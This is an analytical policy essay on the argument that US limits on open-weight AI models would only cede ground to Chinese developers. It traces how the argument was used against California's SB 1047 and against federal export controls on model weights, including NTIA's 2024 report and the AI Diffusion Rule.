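# The China argument against restricting American open-weight AI models

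## What the argument claims

The China argument is an objection to laws that would limit the release of American open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Proponents argue roughly that because an American law binds only American developers, Chinese developers would keep publishing models of similar quality, users would switch to those, and the United States would lose ground without making anyone safer. Technology companies, investors and policy researchers have used the argument against proposals ranging from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models, to federal export controls. The investor Foundation Capital puts it most bluntly, writing in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that Washington can decide what American companies distribute but "can't stop Chinese labs from shipping".

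That short version packs several separate claims together, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model has a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The model learns these weights from many examples during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

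The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program query another), but they never have access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, although its training data and code may stay private. If the developer publishes the data and code too, the model is open-source in the stricter sense used in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). People in the debate often call open-weight models "open source" even when the data and code are private.

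Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about misuse. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the effects. Users can customize the model, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and it works equally well for teaching a model a new language and for removing its refusals to help with an attack. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, which lets a hospital keep its patient data private but also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. People can get around a closed model's safeguards with certain prompts, but the provider can still monitor usage and cut off an account.

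A developer cannot undo any of this. It can take its files off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people keep the copies they already have. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA noted a partial exception for the largest models, which usually need commercial data centers to run, making legal demands somewhat more effective against them than against a model that fits on a laptop. Supporters of open release do not dispute that it is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24 that Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI also joined, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

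Even when a model's weights are private, other developers can try to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This requires only ordinary access to the hosted service. Microsoft and its co-signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models.

### The limits at issue

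Opponents have aimed the argument at five kinds of limit, and these press on a developer with very different force.

Liability means that a developer can be sued for harm connected with its model. Pre-release testing rules require the developer to check for dangerous capabilities before it offers the model or publishes the weights. SB 1047 combined the two. It would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

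Licensing makes public access to a model depend on a government decision. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the 2024 report, mentions licensing the firms that receive weights and requiring official approval of a model's terms of use before release. A milder restriction is mandatory staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while studying the effects.

Under export controls, delivering a model to foreigners counts as an export that needs a license. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Checking nationality would be even harder on a public download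 page, so requiring a license to export weights could amount to a ban on posting them.

According to Just Security, a forum on law and national security, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley would ban outright both the export of AI models to China and their import from China, including open-source models.

### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Withholding American weights does not keep the capability from China.
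2. A limit reduces what American developers release.
3. Chinese developers, whom the limit does not bind, release models good enough to replace the missing ones.
4. Users move to those models.
5. That move gives China something that matters.
6. The limit does not reduce danger, because Chinese weights carry the same capabilities.

Premise 1 treats China as a possible recipient of American technology. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, a full recent statement of the argument, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress. A well-funded competitor has other ways to reach a similar capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists theft of the weights, distillation, API access bought through intermediaries, and independent development. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* raises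 the opposite worry, that developers in "countries of concern" could build on American weights, avoid the cost of training, and so undercut American controls on advanced chips.

Premise 2 concerns incentives within the United States. NTIA warned that restrictions could force investment and talent to relocate to more permissive countries, and Microsoft and its co-signatories fear that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". Neither estimates the size of the effect, which must depend on which of the five kinds of limit is in question. General warnings about "restrictions" omit this distinction.

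Premise 3 was a forecast in 2024, when NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. But by September 2026, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counted most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The premise also requires Chinese developers to keep releasing open-weight models, which is up to them and Beijing. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, described a new edition of Alibaba's flagship Qwen released without its weights, and a draft Chinese rule that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models.

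There are two arguments for premise 4, one based on availability and the other on quality. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use what they can get rather than wait for Washington to settle its access policies. Brookings expects people to adopt the best models whatever their country of origin. The quality argument is awkward for opponents of limits, because if people choose models only by quality, American open models will lose users whenever they are worse than their competitors, whether or not a law restricts them.

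Authors differ on what China would gain (premise 5). Just Security cites commercial returns and lasting influence over security, standards, interoperability and trust, while granting that downloads alone do not amount to products or revenue. NTIA likewise said that wide use of American open models would help the United States set global norms for AI. Hedlin ties the premise to safety, arguing that the United States should develop safer open-weight models or it will cede the global ecosystem to China.

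Premise 6 also has an official version. NTIA wrote that "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy" if other countries able to build such models do not restrict their weights. The premise is similar to premise 3 but stronger, because a Chinese model may be good enough to replace an American one for customer service or routine programming and still be less capable at whatever made the American one dangerous. It also differs from premise 1 because it concerns what anyone in the world can do with a downloaded Chinese model, rather than what China can do.

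### Three conclusions

From these premises, some people conclude that America will lose its technical lead, some that it will lose users, and some that the limit is futile. The word "leadership" is used for both of the first two. When the newsletter From the New World warned that America would "cede technological leadership" on the current trajectory, it was comparing the abilities of Chinese and American models. Microsoft and its co-signatories say leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

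The claim about the technical lead needs premises 1 and 2. Without premise 2, the limit withholds nothing and so does not harm the lead. Without premise 1, withholding would hold back Chinese developers too, and the lead might even grow. The claim also needs a premise that is not among the six, that open release helps keep American developers ahead. NTIA offers some support for it, since outside researchers contribute less when they cannot examine weights, and the field may grow more slowly. But open-weight models generally lag the best American closed ones, as Hedlin points out, and a limit on publishing weights would not restrict the development of closed models. Anyone who predicts a lost lead therefore has to explain how limiting open models would harm closed ones.

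The claim that American models would lose users follows from premises 2 to 5 together: American releases fall, Chinese releases fill the gap, users switch, and the switch matters. It does not depend on premises 1 and 6, so someone can believe that a limit would make the world safer and still object that it would drive users to Chinese models. That objection leaves open whether the added safety would be worth the loss of users.

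The futility claim rests on premises 3 and 6. It requires only that the few users who intend harm would switch, and it does not depend on whether China profits. It also does not need premise 2, because the claim is that even a limit that works exactly as intended would achieve nothing. Where the feared user is the Chinese state itself, the claim rests on premise 1 instead.

Commey states the futility claim precisely enough to check. If a group without access to a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the fraction of the model's usefulness to the group that the restriction still denies it, on average. With Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which is illustrative and not measured, the fraction is about 39 percent after one year and 15 percent after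 two. For opportunistic attackers, who seldom have the means to steal or distill a model, the rate may be close to zero, in which case the restriction denies them almost all of the model's usefulness. Futility in the strict sense requires a very high rate for every group that matters. A Chinese open-weight release of equal capability would have that effect, because amateurs and intelligence services alike could download it. However, a substitute may be adequate for one capability and not another. In Commey's example, a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own.

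The conclusions rest on different premises, so a rebuttal of one may not affect the others. Evidence that American weights helped Chinese developers catch up would weaken premise 1 and the claim about the technical lead, but it wouldn't address the concern that users in Nairobi will switch to Chinese models. Proof that businesses refuse Chinese models would address the concern about users but not the claim that restrictions are futile, since criminals aren't bound by company purchasing rules. If Chinese weights lacked a dangerous capability, limiting it in American weights would not be futile, but most users, who never wanted that capability, might still switch.

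### Duties that permit release and rules that prevent it

A light duty leaves the decision to publish with the developer, who runs a test or files a report and then releases the weights. A preventive rule stops the release, either explicitly or by setting a condition that no open-weight developer can meet. Premise 2 is largely false under a light duty, because American weights still appear, Chinese developers have no new gap to fill, and the United States does not lose its lead or its users because of the duty. Only the futility objection still applies, since somebody who wants an untested model can still download one from China.

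It is not always obvious which of the two a bill contains. SB 1047 did not ban open weights, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said that he supported open source. But the assurance it required against critical harms also covered versions that other people had fine-tuned, which a developer can hardly vouch for. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that the only way to comply might be not to release the weights, and that company lawyers, faced with unclear wording and large liabilities, would advise caution.

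Delay can have a similar effect. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. At that pace, a six-month review could mean that an American model comes out after its Chinese rival, even though the law permits its release.

The argument also depends on how broad the restriction is. NTIA expected targeted restrictions on certain classes of models to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones. If a rule held back only the few most dangerous models, premise 2 would be true of those models but false of the ones most people run. Opponents of the rule who argue that it would drive users away would then have to show that users wanted the models it held back.

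## How the argument was used against California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amendments before the bill went to the governor in September. Several of them changed how the bill would affect open-weight models, so it matters which version each critic was reading. A criticism that was accurate in June could be out of date by the end of August.

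### The bill in its versions

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), placed duties on the developer of any "covered model". A model was covered, regardless of cost, if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) or if it was likely to perform about as well as a model trained with that many.

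Before training, the developer had to judge whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. This included abilities that would emerge only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. If the developer could not rule these out, it had to take precautions and could not start training while there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists the same condition for public release.

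The bill's February text defined a derivative as any copy of the model, modified or not, or any combination of the model with other software. This definition was the most important part of the bill for open weights, because it meant that everyone who downloaded a model held a derivative of it.

By June the bill was narrower and no longer included the clause about similar performance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, describes a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations would have counted as a derivative,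 and the original developer would have had to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as its own model. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before release, which comes close to a license.

The California Legislature passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) on August 28 and 29. This version replaces the certificate with an annual audit and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". It also adds a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning and limits the shutdown duty to models the developer controls.

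| | February | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | None | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or take precautions | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
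| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies and derivatives in "a person's" custody, control or possession | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

### The shutdown dispute

Supporters of open models objected most loudly to the duty to be able to shut a model down, which critics called a kill switch. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so a duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote in *Fortune* that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", and academics in the University of California system made a similar claim in an open letter (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

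Wiener answered the charge on July 1 in a letter to two investment firms that were campaigning against the bill (Wiener 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). He wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The Assembly committee had already told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

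The wording was less clear than either of them claimed. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, stopping a covered model, and stopping "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary reflects the same reading. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) pointed this out in its August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024), and concluded that developers would have to be able to shut down covered models they no longer controlled.

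Wiener could still answer this from the bill's text. The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, and the shutdown duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled, so it did not extend to downloaded copies. Developers should not have to rely on an inference like that when the penalties are large, and the August amendments made it unnecessary by adding "controlled by a developer" to covered models too. After that, the kill switch was no longer a reason to think the bill banned open weights.

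### Which models it would have covered

The bill would have covered no model that was public in the summer of 2024. Its threshold for training a new model was 10^26 operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had taken that many. Lovely made the same point in mid-August. a16z objected that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But it mistakenly used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered.

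a16z cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took a little over 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. So the bill would not have applied to any open-weight model of 2024, but it might well have applied to Meta's next large one.

Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, argued that the bill would also spread to small developers. In an interview the firm published in June, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), he noted that better algorithms let smaller models match the abilities of larger ones, and inferred that the threshold would soon take in many more models. This would have been a fair criticism of the February text, which covered models with performance similar to those above the threshold. Under the June text, better algorithms would have had the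 opposite effect, because a model that needs fewer operations falls below the threshold. Falling prices would also have helped small developers by keeping more models under the $100 million cost threshold. A state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

A better objection is that the bill could hurt even startups that fell below its thresholds. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in remarks that Lovely quotes, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Startups and universities rarely train very large models, but they build on the ones that large companies publish, so they would be worse off if Meta kept its weights private to avoid its own duties under the bill.

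### Who mentioned China

a16z's campaign site, stopsb1047.com, made the claim most directly, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the line and adds that the site offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Fortune (2024), in an article of July 15, attributes almost the same words to the bill's opponents in general. The article names Li, LeCun and Google Brain founder Andrew Ng among those opponents but does not connect any of them with the China claim. It quotes Ng saying only that there are sensible proposals for regulating AI and this is not one of them.

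a16z made its fullest case in its letter of August 2, which mentions China twice. In the introduction, the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that Chinese companies in particular were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", and that this made it the worst time for new burdens. In a section on California's economy, he warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China, which the federal government had labeled a "country of concern". As evidence that companies leave, he cited Apple, HP and Tesla expanding in or moving to states such as North Carolina and Texas, and Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union, but no case of an AI developer moving to China.

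Ramaswamy ends the letter with a section on open models, where he argues that they are easier for governments and the public to examine, that they lower barriers to entry and increase competition, and that an advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to their burdens. He mentions China only in two other passages, neither of which mentions open models, so he never argues that Chinese developers would replace the open weights that Americans stopped publishing. He also names no Chinese model, open or closed.

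Of the six premises, a16z relied on the second, that limits reduce what American developers do, and concluded that the United States would lose its technical lead. It did not argue that users around the world would adopt Chinese models. To support its conclusion, a16z had to show that safety tests on the largest models would slow American developers enough to matter, but it gave no estimate of the delay in its letter.

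Midha came closer to connecting the two subjects. He said that America and its allies faced "adversarial countries" that were not slowing down, and he called the bill "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Later in the interview, he called for open-source collaboration with allies so that America would not fall behind its adversaries. But he did not name any of these countries or describe how losing American open models would help them. Mark Zuckerberg did link open models with China that July, in an essay arguing that closing American models would not keep China from getting them, but his subject was wider than SB 1047.

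LeCun's warning is hard to reconcile with the China argument as opponents of limits make it today. His claim that startups would fail without American open weights implies that they had nothing good enough to switch to. If Chinese weights were good enough, the startups would survive and the US would lose influence instead. Both arguments could hold if Chinese models arrived a few years later, after the startups had failed, but LeCun did not argue this in the remarks Lovely quotes.

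### What the other opponents said

Many opponents gave reasons unrelated to China. According to a *New York Times* report that Lovely cites, OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security issues that the federal government, not the states, should regulate. This objection is about who regulates, so it would apply equally if China had no AI industry, and it is compatible with a federal law stricter than SB 1047. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, likewise wanted California to wait for federal standards.

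Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill focused too heavily on hypothetical existential risks. In a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats made an argument closer to the China argument, but about other American states instead of China. They wrote that if California restricted the publication of capable derivatives, someone could publish them elsewhere in the country and Californians could download them. They concluded that the law would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

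The futility claim is weaker when the other jurisdiction is Nevada rather than China, because a California court can more easily reach a company in Nevada than one in Hangzhou. The claim also misdescribes who had duties under the bill. SB 1047 placed them on the company that trained the original model, not on every hobbyist who posted a modified version, and the company would still have had those duties if it had uploaded the weights from another state.

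The venture capital industry's association, NVCA, made a related point in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). It argued that the bill could leave Californians more vulnerable by holding back businesses that might otherwise develop defenses against models from "outside California's jurisdiction", which includes China but also Texas and France. This argument is more specific than a general warning about leadership, because it depends on American developers becoming slower at defense while others continue. That would be a real harm if the tests caused long delays.

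Other groups concentrated on innovation and open source. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collects objections from several organizations, including the AI Alliance's complaint that the requirements were technically infeasible. An *Open Letter* to Governor Gavin Newsom warned that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, from a group that included R Street Institute, NetChoice and TechFreedom, used Europe as its foreign example, complaining that some of the bill's mandates went further than the EU AI Act.

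### The defenders' answers

Wiener's July 1 letter doesn't mention China, but his replies to other criticisms are relevant to the China claim because that claim depends on how much the bill would have burdened American developers.

Wiener called the bill a "light touch". He wrote that it imposed duties only on developers spending more than $100 million on a model, and that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would do the testing the bill required. If they were going to test anyway, requiring it by law would hardly have slowed them. This argument is good for closed models but weaker for open ones, because a promise to test does not include a promise to withhold the weights if the results are bad.

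His second answer was that the bill did not require a license or government permission to train or release a model. This is correct, but the final text did forbid developers to make a covered model public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological and certain other weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would first judge whether this ban applied, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court.

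Wiener also understated when the attorney general could sue. He wrote in his letter that the attorney general could do so only if a company failed to test or take precautions and a catastrophe followed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis from the month before, the bill also allowed court action over an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and the final text keeps civil penalties for that case. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the bill's cost threshold, and later violations up to 30 percent. Wiener's letter left out this power to penalize a company before anyone was harmed, which a law meant to prevent catastrophes would need.

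Wiener replied to the claim that companies would leave California by saying that the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could avoid the law only by giving up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. a16z answered that the bill contained no such test. a16z was right about the final text, which defines a developer by the computing power and money it spends, with no reference to California. But a definition without geographical limits does not support a16z's claim that developers could avoid the law by moving, and if anything it is broader than the test Wiener described.

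Read literally, the bill's definition included Chinese developers. A Beijing company that trained a large enough model and offered it to Californians would have had the same duties as Meta. In practice, the attorney general would have had some leverage over a Chinese company with American customers or offices, but very little over one that only posted free weights on a public site. The premise that an American law does not bind Chinese developers is therefore roughly right for open weights, because the law would have been hard to enforce against them.

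Supporters of the bill could also argue that Chinese regulators might copy a California safety law rather than exploit it. In 2024 that was a guess about Beijing's intentions, and so was the opposite assumption that Chinese developers would always be free to publish. In 2026, Ding and Anderson reported a draft Chinese rule on "world-leading" models, which suggests that Beijing is at least willing to consider limits, though for its own reasons.

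Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that if it passed, the slowdown critics foresaw "will fail to materialize". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also endorsed the bill. Lovely accused a16z of lying about it, citing the firm's claim that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm". That claim was false, because the July text expressly did not require certainty. *Lies and deception*, a polemic against a16z's campaign, made similar accusations but said there was a reasonable case against the bill, which Timothy Lee and Dean Ball had made in good faith.

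### Vouching for other people's changes

Part of that reasonable case is about what other people do with published weights. Midha compared the bill to making car manufacturers pay for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Unlike a car manufacturer, though, a developer cannot recall what it has released.

The final text of SB 1047 requires a developer's safety plan to include a test of whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk, and to explain how the test deals with "post-training modifications". The bill defines these to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards". A company that fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, takes on the duties of a developer. But removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer remains responsible for the modification most likely to worry a regulator.

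The final text, as drafted in August, counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $10 million or less is neither a covered model nor, unless they combined it with other software, a derivative. This would not have freed the original developer of responsibility, because the bill also applied to harms that the original model "materially enabled", and the test still had to cover the removal of safeguards.

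The same rule would therefore have been harder on open models than on closed ones. The test could take safeguards into account, and a closed model's monitoring and account bans would have counted. An open model's developer could point only to the model's refusals, which users can remove, so it would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them. If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, its developer might lawfully have offered it as a hosted service with strong controls, but publishing the weights would probably have broken the law.

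This shows that a16z was right to complain that the bill favored closed models, and that Wiener went too far in saying it did "nothing to stifle" open-source development. But publishing a large model may still have been possible, because the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee about what strangers would do. Before release, a developer can hire experts to try to fine-tune its model for harmful purposes, which is the kind of testing intended in the February text. If they fail, the developer has good evidence that the weights are safe to publish, though later tools and techniques may make the model more capable than the tests showed.

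The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could already find in public "from sources other than a covered model". A Chinese open-weight model that cost less than $100 million to train would not have been a covered model. On a plain reading, an American developer could then have argued that its own model's answers added nothing to what the Chinese model had already made public. But the exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have helped a developer whose model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. It also did not apply if the only other source was another model above the thresholds.

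So the bill partly answered the futility objection, at least for dangerous knowledge. The legal uncertainty that Understanding AI warned about remained, and it could have led American developers to withhold more than the bill required. That would have helped China only if a Chinese developer had published a comparable model, and the opponents who raised China in 2024 did not include this step in their argument.

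### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he was concerned about which models the bill covered. That criticism is about the bill's thresholds and does not involve China. It also differs from a16z's earlier criticism about open models, since a bill with better thresholds could still have held a developer responsible for what others did with its weights. The bill never took effect, so it provided no evidence on whether Meta would have kept publishing its largest models under such a rule.

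## How the argument was used against export controls on weights

SB 1047 dealt with what developers had to do before releasing a model to anyone, while export controls restrict who abroad may have it. In AI policy, those controls are aimed mostly at China, so both sides of this dispute base their arguments on China. Supporters of controls say that published American weights give Chinese developers something they would otherwise have to build. Opponents answer that a control would reduce American influence while keeping little from China. Federal officials and members of Congress took up the question four times in 2024 and 2025, but none of these efforts led to a limit on publishing weights.

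### What the law counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes two ways to export technology under these rules. A company can send or take it out of the country, or it can release technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second is called a "deemed export" and counts as an export to that person's home country. Releasing source code to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco on a work visa can therefore count as an export to China.

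Using an item does not by itself release the technology in it. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item, or the possibility of access to it, does not necessarily reveal the underlying technology. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat questions and answers as a release of the model. Giving someone access to the weights is a much clearer case and probably is a release, because the weights and the model's architecture together are the complete working model.

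On that reasoning, an open-weight model should be easier to control than a hosted one, but section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published material. Sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials", and both reflect the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exemptions also have a practical basis, because refusing a license to a foreign buyer achieves nothing if the buyer can find the same file on a public site.

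Before a company publishes its weights, BIS can require a license to send them to a subsidiary in Singapore or show them to a foreign employee. After publication, the weights fall outside the regulations. Oddly, this exemption lets a company release its weights to the whole world without a license, even if it would need one to give them to a single foreign customer. To control open weights, BIS would have to withdraw the exemption for them and require a license before the upload.

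The courts might not allow that. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the exemption, accepts that courts treat computer code as speech and apply their strictest test to government orders that stop publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is less sure that weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The doubt is reasonable, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training run produces weights that nobody can read in that way.

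### The NTIA inquiry

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and report to him. NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), followed in February. It concerned general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so.

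GitHub's *NTIA Submission 2024* (2024) defended open weights by comparing them to open-source software, and asked the government to specify which tasks and levels of performance it had in mind. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) came closer to arguing that restrictions would be futile, saying that every prominent recent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one.

That argument is about substitution and does not address developers' nationality, on which the futility claim depends. One of Hugging Face's own examples of a developer releasing weights in stages was Meta, with its first LLaMA model, and a federal limit would have bound Meta. To show that such a limit would fail, opponents needed comparable models from developers beyond the reach of American law, and in early 2024 Chinese developers had not yet taken the lead in open weights.

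NTIA's July report provided the part of the argument about foreign countries, though it also raised the concern that foreign rivals could build on American weights. NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness. It chose the second and advised against restrictions "at this time". Its July 30 announcement described the result as a call for monitoring without mandated restrictions (NTIA, 2024).

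The China argument may have helped the case for waiting, but it cannot have convinced NTIA that foreign releases would defeat any American restriction. If it had, NTIA would have had no reason to keep restrictions on access among the actions the government might take after evaluating future models. NTIA's position leaves room for a restriction if an American model acquires a dangerous ability that no foreign open-weight model has.

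### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024, while NTIA was preparing its report, a bipartisan group of House members introduced the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have amended the 2018 statute to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but Congress did not pass it.

The bill mattered because, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, no law dealt specifically with AI exports, and officials had to rely on general powers such as those in the 2018 statute. The think tank worried about disruption to American universities and other users with no connection to national security. It proposed that lawmakers restrict access to the "core models" that others build on and leave most commercial applications alone.

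A license requirement on core models would be a fairly comfortable compromise for developers of closed models, but it would not help open-weight developers, because the core model is what they publish. The China argument applies fully to this compromise, since the requirement would cover Meta's weights and not Alibaba's. But the think tank's objection was about costs at home, and the bill's failure is poor evidence that concern about China decided the outcome, since most bills die without a floor vote.

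### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration imposed export controls on model weights only in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect on January 13, 2025, cited the danger that advanced models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It tightened limits on chips and added model weights to the list of controlled items as entry 4E091.

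According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. SB 1047 had used the same figure. Companies could not export such weights to countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in a small group of favored countries could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards.

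The export controls did not apply to published weights. OpenAI could not have sent its weights to a customer in Beijing, but Meta could have posted a model of the same size for anyone there to download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a further exemption for closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt. This exemption follows the same reasoning as the futility claim, that restricting a model does little once an equivalent is freely available.

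Before BIS issued the rule, *Curbing Code*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported that key Biden officials privately thought AI's security risks outweighed the costs of control. It also asked how anyone could restrict open-source software. But the rule exempted open weights. In an explanation quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS said the benefits of letting developers publish them "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

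Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also gives a political reason, the backlash against SB 1047. If that is right, the China argument had some indirect influence, because a16z used it in its campaign against the bill. But China was a minor theme of that campaign, and in the sentence from BIS, the agency weighs benefits against risks without making any claim about Chinese substitutes.

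The rule also complicates the premise that American law does not restrict Chinese developers. BIS claimed authority over weights produced abroad if companies trained them in facilities containing controlled chips or computers. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on such equipment would, on paper, have needed an American license to send the weights to another country. It could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights. The premise therefore still held for open weights, and the rule gave foreign developers a small incentive to publish.

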